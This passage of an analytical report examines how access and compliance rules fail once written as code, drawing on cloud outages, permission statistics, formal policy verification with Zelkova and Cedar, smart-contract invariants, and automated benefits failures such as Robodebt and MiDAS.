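The last region took longer to recover because all the restarting programs queried the same database at once and overloaded it. GitLab, whose software service runs on Google Cloud, reports in its *Incident Review* (2025) that the disruption to its users lasted 2 hours 56 minutes. Google's status page was also down, so Google gave its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began.

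Google's report confirms that policy data with blank fields spread worldwide and stopped the program that checks requests. The data concerned quotas, however, and did not change anyone's permissions. The blank fields were a false input, and the code's failure to handle them was a translation error, because nobody meant an incomplete quota policy to block authorised customers.

Google said it would release such data gradually, as it already did with code. It also said it would make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests still go through if a check breaks down. This makes sense for quotas, because at worst some customers use more than their share for an hour. But if the check on a caller's identity failed open, a crash could give strangers access to private files. Someone has to decide for each check whether wrongly refusing a request or wrongly approving one would be worse.

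A similar failure affected Google's AI models on 27 February 2026. According to Google Cloud, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that all its Gemini models rely on, and customers received errors for almost two hours. Engineers restored the old configuration. In both cases, staff could switch off or reverse the faulty change within hours, something Compound's developers had no authority to do.

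An override does not help if it depends on the same bad input as the rule. On 19 October 2026 a UK data centre that hosts part of Google Cloud lost its main power line while a second line was disconnected for repairs. The second line was still live up to the open switch, so the controller detected voltage there and did not start the generators. Staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked them because of the same voltage reading. The batteries ran out before staff could finish the transfer, and the disruption to cloud services lasted about six hours.

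### Figures on permissions and keys

Three industry publications give figures on how common broad permissions and old keys are, but they measure different things.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) has the newest data, collected mostly in September 2026 from the company's own customers. *Identity Security* (2025) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Cloud Threat Report, Volume 6* (2022) is the source of the claim that 99% of cloud identities have excessive permissions. Pernet's *Research reveals that IAM is too often permissive and misconfigured* (2022) gives the definition used for that claim.

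| Source | Publisher's business | Sample | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog | Sells monitoring and security software | Thousands of organisations | AWS users with an active access key whose oldest key is over three years old | 30% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Industry association for cloud security | Surveyed organisations that had a cloud breach | Those naming excessive permissions as a cause | 31% |
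| Palo Alto Networks | Sells cloud security products | Over 680,000 identities at more than 200 organisations | Identities with any permission unused in the past 60 days | 99% |

Datadog's 30% figure concerns the age of access keys, which are long-lived secrets that programs use like passwords. It covers only AWS users with at least one active key. An old key may carry very few permissions, but it gives a thief more time to find and use it. The AWS share has risen from 20% in 2023. On Google Cloud it rose from about 17% to 29% over the same period, while on Microsoft's service it has fallen since 2024 to about 13%.

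Datadog also looked at data perimeters, conditions that limit where a request may come from or which accounts it may involve. Such a condition might have stopped the Capital One attacker from using the stolen credentials outside the bank's network. Datadog found data perimeters at 55% of organisations, up from 40% in 2025, but it counted any organisation with at least one policy that contained a suitable condition. Only 2.3% used AWS's organisation-wide limits on identities for this purpose.

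The Cloud Security Alliance's respondents decided for themselves what counted as "excessive", and many companies stop investigating a breach once they find a plausible cause. The 31% is therefore best read as the share of organisations that blamed permissions, and it overlaps with the 33% that blamed misconfigured services.

### Unused is not the same as unneeded

The 99% figure uses a very strict definition of overly permissive. An identity with 100 permissions that used 99 of them in the past 60 days counts, just like one that used a single permission. The figure doesn't measure how many permissions went unused or whether they were dangerous.

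It also treats a permission as excessive if the work that needs it is rare. If a job runs every d days, and d is more than 60, a 60-day record misses it with probability

1 − 60/d.

| How often the job runs | Chance that a 60-day record misses it |
|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 0% |
| Every 91 days (quarterly) | 34% |
| Every 365 days (yearly) | 84% |

Suppose an identity has five permissions and needs each once a quarter, on unrelated dates. The chance that at least one has gone unused for the past 60 days is 1 − (60/91)^5, or about 88%. The identity would therefore usually count as overly permissive, even though it needs all five.

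Some permissions are meant for emergencies, such as permission to restore a database after a fire or hospital staff's emergency access to records. A longer record of use would include more of these rare uses, but it would also leave obsolete permissions in place longer.

AWS sells a tool, IAM Access Analyzer, that shows when an identity last used its access and can write a narrower policy based on recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using the tool regularly but warns that the generated policy may be too strict.

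A policy generated from logs can also be too loose, because logs show what an identity did, not what it should have done. If Capital One had generated a policy for its firewall role from the logs in April 2019, the tool would have found that the role had recently read hundreds of buckets and could have kept that access.

### What the code needs

Reading a program's code is another way to find out which permissions it needs. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) did this for 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions on demand. Their tool finds each call a function makes to an AWS service, looks up the permission the call requires, and compares the required permissions with those the developer granted. Unlike a log, this analysis can include code that rarely runs.

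The study found excess permissions in 376 of the applications, or 47.7%. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, of which the tool classified 1,896 as necessary and the other 99.65% as excess.

That last percentage depends heavily on wildcards, such as the star in "reports/*". A developer who writes "s3:*" grants every action that AWS's storage service offers, and the researchers counted each action separately. The 184 applications with wildcards in their actions account for about 98% of all granted permissions. The other 605 applications had about 15 permissions each on average, and the tool could remove 62% of them. That share is still large, but it better reflects what happens when developers list actions one by one.

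Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The average number of permissions per application is 419 in the introduction and 683 in the results. If 47.7% of applications have excess permissions, then 52.3% have no excess permissions, but the paper also reports that only 26.1% have permissions that closely match what they need.

In one of the applications, a task list, five functions shared a policy with six permissions, although each function needed only one. The function that displayed tasks could therefore delete them. Most of the applications, 699 of 789, used one policy for all their functions. Permissions that could help an intruder gain wider access were present in 93 applications, but only 19 needed them.

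The tool misses calls that go through some third-party libraries or bypass Amazon's software development kit, so it can wrongly flag a necessary permission as excess. To reduce these errors, it keeps some permissions it can't trace if they involve a service the function uses.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested the reduced policies on five applications, one of which they could not deploy. They report that 29 of the 31 functions in the other four behaved as before on a simulated version of AWS, and 21 of 31 did on the real one. Deployment problems caused most of the shortfall on the real AWS. These counts include functions that failed both before and after the change, which provide little evidence of whether the removed permissions mattered. Without them, 23 functions still worked in the simulation and 15 on AWS. One function broke because the tool had missed a call in a third-party library.

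Excess permissions were thus about half as common here as in the 99% figure. The definitions explain part of the difference, and the samples may too, since small open-source applications differ from large companies' cloud accounts. Pernet reports that in Palo Alto Networks' data, cloud providers' ready-made policies granted 2.5 times as many permissions as policies that customers wrote themselves.

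### Why permissions accumulate

When a permission is missing, a program stops with an error message and somebody soon complains. An unnecessary permission has no visible effect until someone misuses it, which may be years later or never.

A program can end up with far too many permissions even if every grant is justified. For example, a team's program might start with 10 permissions and need all of them. Each quarter it needs three new ones and stops needing two old ones. The team adds the new ones immediately, because the program fails without them, but nobody removes the old ones. After three years the program has 46 permissions and needs only 22.

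Administrators often grant more access than a request requires. A correct fix for an "access denied" error permits only the access that someone needs. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (2017), Xu, Naing and colleagues found that administrators often worked by trial and error, changing settings until the error went away, and that this caused many security mistakes. They put much of the blame on error messages that don't identify the rule that caused the refusal. An administrator who can't tell which permission is missing can still clear the error by granting all of them.

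Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed thirteen administrators of file systems and buildings for *Real Life Challenges in Access-Control Management* (2009). Several people often managed one policy, and the people who decided who should have access were often not the ones who entered the policy into the system. Some systems could not express the policy the organisation wanted. Thirteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they help explain why unneeded access stays in place. The person who could remove it may not know why it is there, and removing it risks breaking something a colleague depends on.

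Yeboah-Duako and Datta give examples of such leftovers in their case studies. One application had 126 grants for an image-recognition service that it never called, perhaps for a feature the developers had dropped or never built. In another, 517 of 570 grants were for a tool that installs new versions of software, and the running program did not need that tool.

Permissions can also grow without any action by the customer. In December 2021, AWS mistakenly added the right to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support service, which was supposed to have access only to descriptions of customers' data. When a provider divides a broad permission into narrower ones, existing policies keep the broad version until somebody rewrites them.

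Defaults also affect how many organisations have long-lived keys. Microsoft creates these keys automatically for its Azure AI services, and Datadog found that 97% of organisations using those services had not changed this setting. On Amazon's Bedrock, a comparable AI service, only 17% of organisations used such keys. The two groups of customers may differ in other ways, but many Azure users probably have keys they never decided to create.

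Incentives probably make the imbalance worse. An administrator who grants too few permissions hears about it the same day, while the harm from granting too many may fall on people outside the organisation, as it did on Capital One's customers. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 44% chose least privilege as a security priority for the next 12 months, more than chose any other, yet 21% had difficulty enforcing it at scale. Automated analysis can find some excess permissions before a policy takes effect, but somebody still has to agree to remove them.

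Leaving them there has probably become more dangerous. In Datadog's data, the median number of serious known vulnerabilities in a cloud service rose from 4 in February 2026 to 16 in November, as AI models helped people find many more software flaws. An intruder who manages to take over a program through one of these flaws gets whatever permissions the program has.

### The harm that policies prevented

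None of these figures measures how much harm access policies prevent. Logs record refused requests, but most refusals may be mistakes, such as a program requesting a file from the wrong folder. Counting every refusal as a prevented attack would make a badly configured system look safer than a well configured one.

The survey also does not measure how much excess permissions increase the risk of a breach. If nearly every organisation has them, nearly every organisation that suffers a breach will have them too. A useful study would compare similar organisations with narrow and broad permissions, recording how often intruders got in and how much they took. The amount taken matters more here, because Capital One's broad role did not let the attacker in.

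The Capital One attacker built a tool to search for cloud servers with misconfigured firewalls, and US prosecutors alleged thefts from more than 30 other organisations. The tool may also have found servers whose roles could read nothing of value. The owners of those servers would have had no data breach to report, so they would not appear among the victims or in a survey of breached organisations.

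## Proof: checking a policy before it is deployed

Capital One's logs showed what its firewall role had read, but not everything it could have read. Finding that out requires examining the policy itself. If the policy is written in code, a program can work out before deployment whether the policy would allow each possible request, including requests nobody has thought of. A human approver can't be checked this way. Colleagues can review an approver's past decisions and ask about a few imagined cases, but the approver may still decide differently when tired or rushed.

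The best argument for writing rules in advance is that people can check them before they are deployed. This argument is stronger when there are many requests. AWS says its authorization engine handles over 1.2 billion requests a second. People could never approve each one, but they can check the policies that determine which requests are allowed.

### How Zelkova compares two policies

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described Zelkova, Amazon's tool for checking AWS policies, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). One of their examples is a university course that keeps its files in a folder called cs240. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students cannot read the answers.

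Zelkova compares the two policies in four steps:

1. It describes a request by variables: who is asking, what they want to do and which file they want. Real requests have more variables, such as the internet address they come from.
2. It turns each statement in a policy into a condition on those variables. The first statement of X becomes "the person is a student and the file is the exam".
3. It joins the allow statements with "or" and adds that no deny statement may match.
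4. It passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that there are none.

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the two policies become

X = (student ∧ exam) ∨ (assistant ∧ (exam ∨ answers))

Y = (any file in cs240) ∧ ¬(student ∧ answers).

The solver first looks for a request that X allows and Y refuses, which means making X ∧ ¬Y true. Within the folder, Y refuses only students who ask for the answers, and X refuses them too, so no such request exists and Y allows everything that X allows. The solver then tries Y ∧ ¬X and finds a counterexample, such as a stranger who asks for the answers, because Y hides them only from students.

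| Request to read a file | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Student, Exam.pdf | allows | allows |
| Assistant, Answer.pdf | allows | allows |
| Student, Answer.pdf | refuses | refuses |
| Student, ClassRoster.pdf | refuses | allows |
| Stranger, Answer.pdf | refuses | allows |

An administrator who tested only the first three requests would think the policies were the same. More tests would help, but they could never cover every possible name and file. The solver covers them all because it works with the conditions instead of trying requests one by one. (In 2018 Zelkova told users only which policy was more permissive. Showing them the counterexample was still planned.)

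Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, as is Harrison and colleagues' safety question for a matrix that cannot grow. Even so, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or a policy uses a feature it can't handle.

The undecidability theorem does not apply here, because Zelkova checks what a policy allows now, not what users could later grant each other. An identity that can edit policies could therefore still widen its own access after a policy passes the check. AWS Config, a service that audits customers' settings, addresses this by rerunning the check whenever a policy changes.

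### What counts as public

Amazon uses Zelkova to label storage buckets as public or not public, and in Block Public Access, which stops customers from accidentally attaching a public policy to their data. In 2018 Amazon's services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), also from Amazon, gives a figure of a billion times a day. These figures measure how much Amazon uses the tool, not how many leaks it has prevented.

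For Block Public Access, Amazon first had to define "public". It originally ignored any access that a policy gave to specific trusted parties, such as a named AWS account, and called the policy public if it allowed any other access. This worked badly for internet addresses, because one company may own millions of them, but a policy that lists enough blocks of addresses opens the data to the whole internet.

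*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D’Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes the solution. After talking to customers, Amazon set the threshold for a public policy at 2^24 addresses, or 16,777,216, the largest block that a single organisation owns. In one example, a policy admits Alice from 2^24 addresses and Bob from another 2^25. The total is 50,331,648, so the policy is public. Without the statement admitting Bob, the total would equal the threshold and the policy would not count as public.

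The method answered within three seconds for 99.999% of 700,000 policies. Each answer is a proof, but what it proves depends on the threshold Amazon set. With that threshold, a policy can pass even if it admits one in every 256 IPv4 addresses.

### Cedar and what it gives up

AWS's policy language existed before anyone tried to analyse it this way. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a language designed so that a solver can always answer such questions. Like AWS's language, Cedar refuses a request unless some rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

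One of their examples is an app for to-do lists. One rule lets every user create lists and see their own, and another forbids interns from creating them. A developer combines these into a single rule but accidentally applies the exception for interns to both actions. The solver returns a request from an intern called Aaron to see his own lists, which the old rules allowed and the new rule refuses. The developer can fix this translation error before deploying the new rule. In their tests, such checks took 75 milliseconds on average.

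To make this possible, Cedar's designers left out general loops and recursion. A policy can do only simple text matching, and can search only through sets and group memberships. Rego, a popular alternative, offers richer text matching and lets policy writers define their own ways of combining rules, but Cutler and colleagues expect that a comparable analysis tool for Rego would be hard to build.

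Cedar also keeps no record of earlier events. If an agent may issue a refund only after checking the customer's identity, a Cedar policy can't establish on its own whether the check took place. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which translates agents' instructions into Cedar, leaves rules about the order of steps to future work. The application could supply "identity checked" as a fact with each request, but the policy would then depend on the application to report this correctly. *LEANGUARD* (2026) instead keeps a journal of earlier events that its rules can refer to.

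Missing data can also cause trouble by making a rule produce an error. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. If that rule is a prohibition, a broad permission elsewhere may then let the request through. Cedar's validator catches most such mistakes in advance, but using it is optional. *LEANGUARD* instead blocks the action if any relevant part of a rule produces an error.

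Cedar's analysis tools are programs and could contain mistakes, so Torlak wrote proofs for five of them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The proofs show that the tools miss no real counterexamples and report no false ones. Zelkova also misses no real counterexamples, but it can report false ones. Building the underlying framework took 158 hours of modelling and 505 hours of proof, after which the five tools took one working day. Torlak ran a demonstration version on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers and found possible mistakes, such as redundant rules, in three of them.

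Torlak's proofs assume that the solver works correctly and that the data include every user and file the policies mention. AWS runs a translation of the proved version into another programming language, and developers test the two against each other daily. These gaps are much smaller than those in ordinary software testing.

### Invariants in smart contracts

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically, usually with a computer's help, that a program has a given property. A policy like X or Y gives one answer to one request, but a smart contract also changes its own records, so a proof about it has to cover every sequence of transactions. The usual method is to find an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every transaction preserves.

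The DAO's bug is a good example. Let E be the ether that the fund holds and B the total of its members' recorded balances. The fund can pay everyone as long as

E ≥ B.

Suppose a member withdraws b. If the program reduces the member's balance before paying, B falls by b and the condition still holds. The payment then reduces E by b, which gives E − b ≥ B − b. The condition therefore holds at every step, however many withdrawals there are.

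The DAO's code sent ether before it reduced the recipient's recorded balance. If the fund held 100 ether and recorded balances totaled 100, a withdrawal of 10 left 90 ether against recorded balances of 100 while the recipient's program was running and could call the withdrawal function again. An attempt to prove that the ether held (E) is at least the total of recorded balances (B) whenever outside code takes control would have failed at that step and shown where the bug was.

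Such a proof takes certain things as given:

- *Inputs.* A lender can prove that it never lends more than 80% of the reported value of the collateral. The proof is still valid when the report is wrong.
- *Keys.* A proof that only the owner can change a program applies equally to someone who has stolen the owner's key.
- *Configuration.* A proof that a bridge releases tokens only after every required verifier has confirmed a message is true even if the bridge requires only one.

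The third assumption failed at KelpDAO, whose audited contracts worked as designed. Runtime Verification points out in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) that the single verifier was a setting outside the audit's scope. The property that mattered was therefore outside the model. The firm argues that a wider model that treated the verifier as something that could be compromised would have shown the danger before release. It sells this kind of modelling, but acknowledges that a model does not guarantee safety. KelpDAO's contracts had also been audited, not formally verified.

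The lending service Euler let borrowers donate their collateral to its reserves without checking that what remained still covered their loans. For example, a hypothetical borrower with $150 of collateral and a $100 loan could donate $70. The remaining $80 would not cover the loan, so the service would be left with a bad debt. To catch this flaw, a proof would have had to show that borrowers stay solvent after donating, not only that the donation function moved the right amount.

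### Assertions checked before each transaction

Developers can also have the network's operator check conditions while a contract is in use, as Elem and Talmon suggest for very fast attacks. In Phylax Systems' Credible Layer, these conditions are called assertions, and the operator simulates each transaction to see whether it would break one. Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, added the system in January 2026.

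Early adopters include Euler, Malda, Turtle/Lagoon and Denaria, each with one to six assertions. One Euler assertion is that a healthy account cannot become subject to liquidation in a single transaction. Denaria's *Beyond Audits* describes an assertion that the trading service's total collateral must always cover what it could owe on open positions.

Assertions need less work than a proof because the operator checks only the current transaction. They can protect contracts that are too complicated to verify, and Linea says developers do not have to change the contract's code. But they work only on networks that run the check, and users must trust the operator to run it.

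*Verify the security of your capital*, a sales page for the Credible Layer, argues that suitable assertions would have stopped the attacks on Euler and Mango Markets. That is plausible, but the right assertion is much easier to choose after an attack. Assertions can also be difficult to word, because developers have to decide which transactions they apply to. A fall in the market can make many healthy accounts open to liquidation at once, so if Euler's assertion covered price updates, it would block accurate prices.

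### Stating what must never happen

A proof shows that a program has a stated property under stated assumptions. It can remove many translation errors, and it can reveal excess permission if someone specifies the limit. It can't show that the property is what people wanted. Suppose the company with the salary file had proved that only human resources could read files under "staff/". The proof would still have been correct after a colleague saved a copy under "reports/", where the agent could read it.

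People may not agree on what they want either. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), Cook, who leads this work at Amazon, says one of the field's biggest challenges is getting people to agree on rules and how to interpret them. Cook's colleagues had trouble agreeing even on exactly what AWS's own policies meant. AI can help write the code, but it doesn't remove this problem. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a language model writes Cedar policies and a solver compares them with a target set beforehand from reviewed material. If the reviewers overlooked a mistake in the target, a policy with the same mistake will pass.

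A proof also cannot detect compromised approvals. A request made with a stolen credential looks the same as a genuine one because the formula has no variable for whether the right person is using the credential. A proof can still establish limits on what a thief could do. If Capital One had proved that its firewall role could not read customers' files, the attacker who used that role could not have read them either.

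Defenders of written rules reply that people can state a few things that must never happen and prove that they won't, which is far easier than stating everything a system should do. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes a tool built on Zelkova for this purpose. A company lists critical permissions that its developers must not grant, and can then block any policy that grants one. Cook similarly proposes specifying the "envelopes" within which AI agents may operate, and then reasoning about what they could do inside them.

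Even a short list may be hard to write. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* notes that few customers have the skills to specify security properties formally. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer therefore finds who has access to something and asks the customer which access was intended. An administrator who never thought to forbid strangers from reading the exam answers will probably object when the tool lists strangers among those who can. The administrator still has to use judgement, but only once for each finding instead of once for each request.

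The defenders' reply is convincing where the machine can observe what a rule forbids. "Never release tokens that nobody has locked on the other blockchain" is short and obvious, and enforcing it would have prevented the KelpDAO theft, but the contract that released the tokens could not read the other blockchain and had to rely on the verifier. "Never let the agent read salary data" is just as short, but AWS's example policy checks only where a file is stored, not what it contains.

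## Compliance rules in code: experiments, audits and official inquiries

Programmers who encode a statute or an industry standard can't reword it, and courts or regulators decide what it means. But the programmers still have to interpret it, and they may not notice they are doing so. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) says that people long treated this work as a literal translation of law into code, and that researchers now question the value of that approach. Experiments in which several people encoded the same rule give good reason to doubt it.

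### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had 52 computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, automate the enforcement of speed limits. The students received speed readings from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on a real commute and a hand-made but realistic set of speed limits. Working alone, each had two weeks to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

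In one experiment, participants each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets for the same drive. The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 mph. Rebecca Beyer's *Can We Harness AI?* (2023) reports that, for the 66-minute drive, the group told to implement the "letter of the law" issued 498 tickets and the group told to implement the "intent of the law" issued one. These figures are presumably averages across each group's programs. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

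Some students worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and the researchers also explained it aloud to one group. Accounts differ on which students received the specification. According to the passage quoted in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), it was the second group, but in Beyer's account that group worked from the law's intent.

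Comparing a speed with a limit is easy, but deciding what counts as one offence was harder. In an invented example, a car whose speed is recorded once a second exceeds a 55 mph limit on three hills, for 20, 15 and 5 seconds, without reaching 60 mph.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 mph | 40 |
| Each continuous stretch above 55 mph | 3 |
| Each continuous stretch above 60 mph, to allow some tolerance | 0 |

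If engineers replaced the sensor with one that takes ten readings a second, the first program would issue 400 tickets for the same drive. Speed limits were not written for continuous measurement, since an officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket. H. L. A. Hart's concept of open texture is usually explained with words like "vehicle", but here it affected a numerical rule.

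Hills caused a similar problem in the experiment, pushing the car over the speed limit even when the cruise control was set to the limit. A police officer would probably have ignored this, but a program counts it as a violation unless someone has written in a tolerance. Most of the students did not want their own driving to be monitored by the systems they had designed.

The experiment shows that "enforce the speed limit" is far from a complete instruction, and the researchers recommended writing a specification and testing rigorously. It can't show how often working speed cameras make mistakes, because the students had no legal training and a real police force would presumably test a program before using it.

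### Adding lawyers

Lawyers also differ in how they turn legislation into code. In *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) ran a two-week experiment in which legally trained people separately encoded Australian copyright legislation. Their code was more similar when they first agreed on the key legal terms, or "atoms", but they still made different choices.

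Two coders can structure a rule differently and still write programs that give the same answers. For example, one might treat "publishes a photograph" as a single condition, while the other splits it into "publishes" and "the work is a photograph". But if one coder thinks a photograph on a private web page is published and the other doesn't, some users will get different answers. Agreeing on terms beforehand reduces both kinds of difference, though everyone may agree on a mistaken reading.

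*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding a legal expert prevents mistakes. Fifteen teams built a web tool from the same excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code. Nine teams had only one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and most student loans. Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately.

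Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from each type of team. Some tools implied that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. Others stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had a student loan would never learn that bankruptcy might cancel it.

Most of the law students seem to have understood the statute, but the programs did not reflect their understanding. Their outlines didn't say whether the tool should stop or continue after a "yes". Programmers followed the outline even when the law student later corrected it aloud. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. The members of the mixed team that succeeded taught each other, and its law student eventually wrote instructions that were close to code.

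Escher and colleagues say that including a legal expert did not lower the error rate, but only one of six mixed teams and one of nine others succeeded, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The participants were also students who worked for less than five hours, in conditions like those of a hackathon or a small non-profit, and the researchers caution against applying the result to companies that have refined their tax software for decades. Most participants were nevertheless willing to put their tool on a website that gives legal advice.

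### Language models as translators

A language model could translate legal rules into code much more cheaply. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which a January 2024 version of ChatGPT turned four English legal statements into executable logic. In one place, its code used a programming interface that did not exist. The author ran a single session, judged the results alone, and noticed three of the failures only when preparing the paper.

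Models have improved so much since January 2024 that this test is a poor guide to how often a current one would fail. The failures the author missed are more relevant today, since they were missed despite the author knowing the formal language, looking for mistakes and having only four statements to check.

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which evaluators rated 60% of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation as equal to or better than versions made by people. GPT-4's versions could earn that rating and still be wrong if most of the human versions were wrong, as most of the bankruptcy tools were.

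*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) tries to preserve more of the law's structure. A model writes each provision as Python code, using fixed categories for rules, conditions and references to other paragraphs. This should make it easier for a reviewer to find a dropped cross-reference, such as one to an exception three paragraphs later, though the reviewer still has to know what the exception means.

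### Colorado's benefits system

The Colorado Benefits Management System determines who qualifies for the state's public benefits. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron reported that programmers had encoded hundreds of its rules incorrectly. For example, the system asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that Escher and colleagues note appears in neither the law nor the administrative guidance.

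These translation errors had the effect of new legislation, but a legislator would have had to openly propose asking applicants whether they were beggars. Citron argued that programmers inevitably alter rules when they encode them, in ways that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review. A later article, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), says that programmers of benefits systems introduced wrong rules more often through mistakes or inattention.

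Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that in 2008 Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the US Department of Agriculture because of errors in processing food assistance. Not all of that sum can be attributed to wrongly coded rules. County workers might need 80 screens for a moderately complex application and had to copy data from one screen to another by hand, which presumably also caused errors.

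### Michigan's fraud findings

From late 2013 to mid-2015, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). A few months later, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed only 6,872 (47.5%) of the 14,454 cases it had reviewed so far, out of 28,000. The two reviews apparently covered different batches of cases.

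In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,900 cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a worker earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and correctly reports no wages for the other nine. Averaging assigns $400 to every week, so the worker seems to have hidden $400 in each of those nine weeks.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. The fault in these cases was therefore probably in the agency's method, since a program that divided by 13 correctly would still have accused the worker.

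The 47.5% only approximates the rate of false accusations. The agency reversed these averaging cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which employers often did not, so some of the people cleared may have under-reported their wages. But the agency was reviewing its own decisions, which could have made it slower to admit mistakes. Neither review measured how much fraud MiDAS missed.

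### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used averaging to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It began in 2015 and covered payments going back to the financial year 2010–11. Few failures of automated rules are so thoroughly documented. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, received over 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

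The scheme relied heavily on spreading a person's income evenly over time. To see how this affects someone with uneven income, suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then has no work for the other half and claims the benefit.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
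|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | none | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | $600 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | $200 |

The year's earnings are $26,000, or $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. On that figure, the benefit would be

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $200.

The government therefore appears to have overpaid $400 in each of 13 fortnights and asks for $5,200 back, though the worker was entitled to all of it. Averaging would have given the right answer if the worker had earned $1,000 every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

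The Royal Commission found that the scheme's use of averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero (summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, 2024).

A Colorado programmer could have found and corrected the "beggars" mistake by comparing the code with the law, but Australia's code could carry out the officials' instructions perfectly and still produce unlawful debts. A test and a formal proof against the specification would both have succeeded. Escher and colleagues cite research suggesting that Robodebt's developers could have followed standards offered by lawyers and state officials, but preferred a design that saved money.

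The six failure types in this report don't fit Robodebt well. The averaged income was a false input, but because officials had decided to treat an estimate as a fact, not because anyone had tampered with the data or misread a field. One could also call Robodebt a translation error, with Parliament as the rule's author, but that might suggest a better programmer would have prevented it.

### A faulty shop that passed

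Some compliance programs check whether someone else has followed a standard. Online shops that take card payments must meet the payment card industry's security standard, and they can pay a company to scan and certify their site. If the scanner passes a site with security flaws, the shop's customers remain exposed, and the owner may not look further because the site has been certified.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao, in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), tested six such scanners on a shop they had built with deliberate security flaws. After each scan, they fixed only what was required for a certificate. Scanners certified the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities, and none of the six fully followed the industry's own scanning guidelines.

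This experiment is stronger evidence than an audit of real shops in one respect, because the researchers knew exactly which flaws were there. It does not show how many real shops have them. A pass meant only that the scanner had found no flaw that it required the shop to fix, which is weaker than meeting the standard. There may also be a commercial reason for leniency, since the shop chooses and pays for the scanner.

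### What gets encoded and what is left to people

Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026) examined 399 public code repositories that used nine common policy-as-code tools, in what they describe as the first large-scale study of its kind, *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*. They analysed which tools the projects used and read policy files to see what the rules were for. They found that adoption varied widely.

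Repositories rarely record which rules people decided not to encode. To identify those rules, researchers would have to start from a regulation and check whether a program, a person or nobody handles each requirement. Public projects may also differ from banks and hospitals, which have more regulations to follow and usually keep their policies private.

The Capital One case gives some idea of what automated checks miss. One of the regulator's concerns was whether the bank's board had held managers to account. A tool can check that a database is encrypted because encryption is a setting, but no setting records board oversight, so a company could pass every automated check and still fail in that area.

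The bankruptcy experiment shows what can happen when a program must handle a requirement that needs judgement. Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", and US courts use two different tests for undue hardship.

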